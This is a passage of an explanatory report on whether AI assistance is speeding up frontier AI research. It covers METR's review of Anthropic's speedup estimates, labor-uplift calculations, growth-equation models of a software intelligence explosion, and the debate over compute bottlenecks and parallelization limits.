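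Anthropic's private estimates, as far as METR could disclose them, were close to METR's own. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

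The evaluators who saw the confidential data had not expected the conclusion they reached, which makes it somewhat more credible. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

A single large jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying pace, could also explain the shape of the index data. METR's data on unreleased models make this less likely, because the later models stayed on the steeper line. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. On that reading, progress still accelerated, but by less.

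Large-scale reinforcement learning could also explain the faster rise in Anthropic's scores, without any help from AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), pointed out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. This is compatible with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR also thinks that AI is now what keeps progress at the faster pace, but its reasons are among the redacted material. OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new rate after 2024, so a lasting speedup does not by itself show that AI is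 responsible.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, estimated how large a labor uplift would explain METR's findings. If training compute grows at its old rate, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the labor uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months they need an even greater uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift was 10, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

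This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra thought the two figures matched surprisingly well. But the staff polls add little support because they measured how much faster people felt at their own work, and METR's survey shows that people give much higher estimates for speed than for value.

Tadepalli had used an uplift of 7 to explain METR's findings in the earlier explainer, but then worked out what that number would imply. Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its frontier AI models. The 98% figure fits the assumption that a research team's effective speed grows with the square root of its headcount, which makes working seven times as fast equivalent to having 49 times as many people. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either implication, and suspects that the form of the question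 inflates their answers. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%.

OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, and Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. Because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, this is a rough lower bound on the uplift compared with no AI at all. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3.

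The other main objection is that Anthropic's computing power for experiments may have grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as the old trend would predict, Greenblatt's model gives a progress multiplier of 1.24 with no uplift from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more computing power.

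*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) developed this into an estimate. If a company increases experimental compute by the same factor as AI increases its researchers' output, then under the exponents in Greenblatt's model, labor accounts for 55% of the faster software progress and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% includes both, AI labor accounts for 44% of the acceleration and experimental compute for 36%.

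The table applies Greenblatt's model to the uplift estimates discussed so far. In the third column, experimental compute stays on its old trend, and in the last it rises in proportion to the uplift.

| Labor uplift | Where the estimate comes from | Progress multiplier, compute on trend | Progress multiplier, compute raised equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Tadepalli, from OpenAI's survey | 1.1 | 1.2 |
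| 1.55 | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | Kwa, from code output | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Tadepalli's earlier explainer | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

METR's figure of 1.9 requires an uplift of 4.7 if experimental compute stayed on trend, but only about 2.4 if compute grew proportionally. Kwa's estimate from code output is close to 2.4. If compute grew proportionally, the staff's answers of 4 and 12 would imply much faster progress than METR measured. The formula omits the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would raise every required uplift, so the match with Kwa's estimate is suggestive at most.

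Tadepalli's split depends on Anthropic getting more compute for experiments without steeply rising prices. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, notes that this is probably false, since the company must buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. But by Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

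If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them easy to prepare, METR could fairly credit AI with the extra progress. But a forecast of further acceleration has to treat AI assistance and compute separately, because better models do not automatically come with more chips. Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown since October 2025.

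### What the companies report about themselves

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

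DeepMind also caught up with its competitors on public benchmarks during 2026. Tadepalli had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, and now takes DeepMind's progress as evidence that the speedup from AI does not yet determine which company leads. This evidence is fairly weak, because Google could have closed the gap by spending more on computing power, and Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind.

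Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, has since given AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. The situation may also have changed since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely.

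In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any of people's time, and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish everything 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervision takes time and Claude may be leading the easier projects.

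Anthropic's code output has grown even faster. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reported, citing a securities filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Under Kwa's square-root rule, that increase would give an uplift of 6.7, which Greenblatt's model would convert to a progress multiplier of 2.2 even without extra experimental compute. Since METR measured about 1.9 for all causes together, the additional code is probably worth less per line than earlier code. Kwa's result is also robust only for increases of around eightfold, so it is a poor guide to a 45-fold increase.

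Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

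## When a research feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Most recent work on premise 3, the claim that automated research would keep accelerating, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Let E be the amount of effective research labor. The equation is

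dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ ÷ A^β, so better software slows growth unless labor increases enough to compensate.

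Human labor grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better software supplies more labor, and the simplest assumption is that E grows in proportion to A. This is clearly right for efficiency improvements, since halving the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. Other improvements make each AI researcher more capable, and Chan and colleagues admit that treating these as a proportional increase in numbers is questionable. It could understate the gain, because one genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could. It could also overstate the gain, because an AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*.

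With E proportional to A, and A set to 1 at the moment of full automation, the equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

and g is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate at any later time is g × A^ε. If ε is negative, growth slows as software improves. If ε is zero, growth is a steady exponential, A = e^(gt). If ε is positive, growth keeps accelerating. The returns to software research, r = λ/β, give the same three cases, because r is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0. Except when ε is zero, the solution is

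A = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε).

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and ε 0.39. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a g of about 1.1 a year, so software efficiency triples every year. The table shows how many times better software becomes with these values, and with two lower values of ε.

| Years after full automation | ε = −0.2 (r about 0.8) | ε = 0 (r = 1) | ε = 0.39 (r about 1.39) |
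|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 149 |
| 5 | 41 | 245 | no value |

The last cell has no value because the third curve reaches infinity after 1/(εg), or about 2.3 years. Each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as with the shrinking doubling times for task length. In the first column, software still improves after five years, but at about half its original rate.

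The equation must stop describing reality some time before the date when it predicts infinitely good software, and nobody who uses it expects otherwise. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares this to physics, where researchers take an infinity in a model as a sign that something they left out must take over. In a famous example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That curve also had to fail before its final date, but for much of history the population's growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to its size, as such a curve requires. The equation for AI could likewise fit a large and important stretch of progress before it fails.

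Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether the loop accelerates or fades, but not whether takeoff is fast or slow. If r were 1.05 with the same β and g, the blow-up would come after 18 years. A fading loop can be very fast if automation gives research a large initial boost. Suppose automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast, so that g is 11 instead of 1.1. Even with ε at −0.2, software would improve 336-fold in the first year, more than the steady exponential with g at 1.1 achieves in five years.

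### Estimating r from past research

Because people have done nearly all AI research so far, estimates of r come from the history of human work. If software quality grew at a steady rate while the research workforce also grew, the extra labor must have just offset the growing difficulty. Then λ times the growth rate of labor equals β times the growth rate of quality, and r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of labor.

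Chan and colleagues' values are averages from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a fading loop. Ho and Whitfill measured labor by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. This gives the wrong r if outsiders also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate.

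The separate exponents are less certain than their ratio, because steady growth can be used to estimate the ratio but not the individual values. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, then β is 0.72 and ε is 0.28, which delays the blow-up from 2.3 years to 3.3.

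Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They count both people and computing power for experiments as research effort. Their result is sensitive to the efficiency figure, and the published estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort tripled, a tenfold efficiency gain would make r 2.1, while a 2.5-fold gain, one estimate for training at the largest scale, would make it 0.83.

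The research group Forethought has done the most to develop this argument. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They varied r from 0.4 to 3.6 and allowed for an initial boost from automation and an upper limit on software efficiency. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. These percentages largely reflect Davidson and Houlden's judgment about the ranges, but they show that even leading proponents of the feedback argument consider the most extreme outcomes unlikely.

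Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true r could be lower or higher than estimates from past data. Computing power grew rapidly during those years and probably accounts for some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers, so r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r. Economists have also tested the equation mostly on industries that grew by a few percent a year, and it may not hold when growth is many times faster.

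### The objection from diminishing returns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science is already a self-improving system of this kind. Discoveries lead to better tools, which help scientists make more discoveries. The people and money devoted to science have grown exponentially, but in Chollet's view its progress has been roughly linear. An intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to continue through many rounds of improvement. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this is unlikely if researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

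Computer chips are the standard example of research getting harder over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling chip density about every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This shows that β is above zero, which the growth equation already assumes, but not that r is below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r was about 5. Chips did not set off an explosion, because people did the research and their number did not grow in proportion to the chips' power. If better chips had supplied proportionally more researchers, the same returns would have produced rapid acceleration.

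However, the chip figure is not a good estimate for AI software. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which paid for equipment as well as labor, and labor alone would have achieved less. Returns also vary widely between fields. The same paper's figures for the whole American economy imply an r of only about a third, which fits Chollet's view of science in general. Neither number is enough to settle the question for AI, so the answer still depends on the direct estimates, which have wide intervals.

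Chollet's claim that progress is linear also depends on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Switching between such scales can turn an exponential into a straight line, but a quantity that becomes infinite on one scale does so on the other too. A straight line on one chart is therefore weak evidence that a feedback loop would fade.

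Thorstad's point about many rounds is harder to answer. With ε at 0.39, progress becomes ten times as fast only after about 8.5 doublings of software quality, a 360-fold improvement, and r has to stay near 1.39 throughout. Improvement on this scale has happened before. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power required to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold in seven years. But research staff and computing power grew enormously over that period. There is also no comparable record for larger improvements, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

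### Partial automation

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, tenfold better software yields less than tenfold more effective labor. If labor grows as A^s, with s below 1, the loop accelerates only when s × r is above 1. With r at 1.39, s must exceed 0.72, so tenfold better software must supply at least 5.3 times as much labor.

Cunningham and colleagues turned a condition like this into something a company could measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, making training 2.7 times as efficient is worth about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if research effort also rises 2.7-fold over those 6.5 points, or about 15% per point.

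They estimated that the actual gain had averaged about 9% per point. To get this figure, they attributed the whole fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported to Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding tool in February 2025. They think the survey answer is too high. Even if it were accurate, software research would be only 2.1 times as fast in Greenblatt's model, a gain of about 5% per point.

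This puts the loop below the threshold on average, but the threshold drops to 11% if r is 1.39 instead of 1. The most recent points also probably produced larger gains than the earlier ones, because models went from being of doubtful use for research to writing most of the code. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

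Uneven automation could also produce a spurt that later stalls. If training split its computing power equally between two processes and AI could improve only one of them, eliminating that process's computing needs would double overall efficiency. Progress would then stop until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, rather than in designing new architectures, where results are harder to check. A few months of rapid acceleration could therefore come from the easier work, without showing that the whole loop can sustain itself.

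### Delays between generations

The equation also assumes that each improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a better model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether the mathematical infinity can occur.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even a minute, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so software quality stays finite. It could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shortened so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case. If AI researchers ran on the computers they were improving, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on,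 so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Growth can still be fast without becoming infinite. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed three-month delay to the equation and kept r at 1.39. Software quality then stayed finite, but in the long run its logarithm doubled about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a tenfold total improvement would become a hundredfold after 6.4 months and ten-thousandfold after another 6.4.

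Ord finds a gentler path plausible, in which growth accelerates while automation shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off. On this path, the growth equation could fit well for a while and then fail long before software reached any limit on quality. The speed of the exponential phase depends on how far companies can shorten training runs and experiments.

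### How early an observer could tell

Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months are consistent both with the start of an explosion and with growth that never reaches infinity. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can show which is happening without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because later changes in growth can always offset earlier ones. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, though limited.

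Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth under very favorable conditions. In their model, progress comes as separate ideas that arrive at random times, and the observer sees every one. The observer also knows the initial rate at which ideas arrive and how much each idea would speed up the next if the loop were accelerating. The observer accepts a 5% chance of error. The table gives their results, in months, for an ε of 0.39 and software that initially doubles about every 4.5 months, a faster start than the g of 1.1 used above.

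| Improvement from each idea | Blow-up date (5% to 95% range) | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

In this model, whether the explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1. Chance affects when it happens, and much more so if progress depends on a few large ideas. An observer then also has few data points for judging r. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer can tell whether r is above 1 only when progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start.

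Uncertainty about r matters even more for the date. Li and colleagues built an illustrative probability distribution from the first of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.7 to 2.1. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the distribution still gives a 15% chance that the blow-up takes more than five years, because r might be only slightly above 1.

Real observers know much less than the one in the model, because they do not see individual ideas and nobody knows how large a typical one is. After one year, the fading, steady and accelerating loops in the first table have improved software 2.7-fold, 3.0-fold and 4.2-fold. Published estimates of past algorithmic progress for the same period differ by more than these figures do.

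Waiting for a clear signal could therefore use up most of the time available to respond. If each idea doubles software quality, there is a 14% chance in the model that the blow-up comes within a year of AI fully automating the research. A government that needed a year to prepare safeguards and wanted to be 95% sure of finishing in time would have to start before full automation.

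## Whether limits on computing power and training time would stop the loop

The growth equation includes only research labor, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Better software can double an AI workforce in months, while a company's stock of chips depends on factories, electricity and money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

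In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls limited computing power the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. According to this objection, AI systems doing research could at first use the available chips better than people do, but once they used the chips as well as possible, adding more researchers would help little. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each improvement would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

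### How easily labor can replace computing power

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function. If C is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labor, effective research effort is

R = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a sets the importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ percent more computing power per worker. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a), which is Greenblatt's model of software research if a is 0.45.

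Suppose the weights are equal, computing power stays at 1 and labor rises from 1 to 10. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Adding more labor shrinks only the 0.05, so effort can never exceed 2. The same tenfold increase in labor raises effort to √10, or about 3.2, at σ = 1 and to about 4.3 at σ = 2. The table extends the example to much larger workforces.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
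|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives how σ affects the feedback loop when computing power is fixed. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever the returns to software research, r, are above 1, as in the simple growth equation. If σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates only if r times the weight of labor exceeds 1. With r at 1.39 and Greenblatt's labor weight of 0.55, the product is 0.76 and the loop fades. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so the loop must eventually fade as long as ideas keep getting harder to find.

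A loop that eventually fades could still speed up research a great deal first. At σ = 0.83, research could become up to 32 times as fast before the difficulty of finding ideas slowed it down. At σ = 0.5, its speed could at most double, and Anthropic may already have passed that limit, unless extra computing power for experiments explains much of its acceleration.

Economists have estimated σ for other industries. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson reports that estimates across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100.

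Davidson points out that these figures are a weak guide to AI research because they typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. In the example above, doubling the labor raises effort 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5, 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2. An economist would need very accurate data to tell these apart, yet they lead to very different results once labor grows a thousandfold. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganize in weeks rather than the years that human companies take.

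### What the leading companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to directly measure σ, which describes how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used in published models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, the two are good substitutes.

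By this measure σ was 2.58, which would let the loop accelerate. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can afford. Because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, each of these experiments became more expensive, even compared with wages. Companies kept paying for them instead of relying more on labor. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

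The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power went to experiments implies that research used nine times as much as training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could bias the results for both versions. The near-frontier version is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data.

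The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu found similar results when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, or left out 2024. A different way of calculating the price of computing power lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar even though it is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies that research could reach at most about 325 times its present speed, so the difference would matter only late in an explosion.

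Newer work has not resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive. They also cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new algorithms help only very large models, automated researchers could invent them quickly and still have to wait for enough chips to use them. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected to train ever larger models, and they might find different ones if computing power stopped growing.

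*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a different use of chips, which is running the AI researchers themselves. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task, a company has to spread the same chips over more work. An explosion therefore requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient to run, and fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred 49% of the time, and efficiency was the tighter constraint 80% of the time. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% does not account for the main objection, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

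Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. At σ = 1, holding computing power fixed would therefore cut their estimates of r to a third, and all of their central estimates would fall below 1.

Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on past spending would add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much they achieve. They also want to test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Only organizations with enough chips for a frontier training run could carry out that test fully.

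Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labor at random too, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to save money. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would have to be precise enough to distinguish between 1.33, 1.41 and 1.46. AI agents are more promising, because a company could increase their number a hundredfold.

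### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Davidson replies that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Labor and experiments could then grow together, and if they grew at the same rate, research effort would grow as fast as software quality whatever the value of σ. The loop would then accelerate whenever r was above 1.

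This works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful as the best models improve. If experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms do not help, because companies use the same gains to make those runs more ambitious. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. Algorithmic progress nevertheless did not slow down. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, though a weaker bottleneck is still possible.

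A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly pointed out that the ratio of labor to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this compelling against the simplest bottleneck model but less so against the one based on near-frontier experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also provides some direct support for the near-frontier model, finding that the algorithms that help most at large scale tend to take the most computing power to discover and validate.

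Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment by designing it well, choosing more promising ideas and stopping early when a result is clear. The production function treats labor as a quantity, so it leaves out the effect of smarter researchers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times. These are guesses from a small group, and the gain could not all come from better use of experiments, but they suggest that talent matters a lot even when computing power is limited.

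More efficient inference, which means running trained models with less computing power, could free some chips for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If AI researchers eventually used half of a company's research chips, reducing their use to almost nothing would nearly double the computing power left for experiments. The company could make that useful gain only once. More efficient inference would also let it run more AI researchers, which would still need experiments.

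Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower estimates imply ceilings on the speed of progress that seem implausibly low. If unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress only five times as fast, they would have found surprisingly little to improve. Davidson bases this judgment on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, and accepts that a skeptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

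Within that range, Davidson expects computing power to matter little early in an explosion and much more later. But the difference could appear fairly early. With a thousand times the labor, the example gives a 10-fold speedup at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

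### Designing and building more chips

AI could also increase the supply of computing power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, compared with 50% for software.

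Chip production gets the highest figure partly because it depends less on new ideas. Repeating the same research produces no new discoveries, but a company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many chips with the same process.

Ord estimates that one cycle of improvement can take seconds for the software tools around a model, months for its main training run, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips. AI might shorten the lithography cycle considerably, but engineers would still have to build and test the machines.

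Companies can get more chips without waiting for a new technology. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power, and worldwide capacity is already growing about 3.3-fold a year. When chips are the bottleneck, the maximum research effort rises in proportion to their number. But past progress already relied on rapid growth in computing power, so growth at the same rate may only offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Construction also faces local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

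*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between research fields with feedback from economic growth. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of other research led to a mathematical infinity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. AI could far exceed human ability well before then, but the result supports an eventual explosion much more strongly than a takeoff lasting a year or two.

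### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even with unlimited chips, researchers could not do everything at once. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to plan the next. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models leave out these dependencies. These models account for some duplicated effort, but progress in them can still become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

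Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better technology, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results still hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

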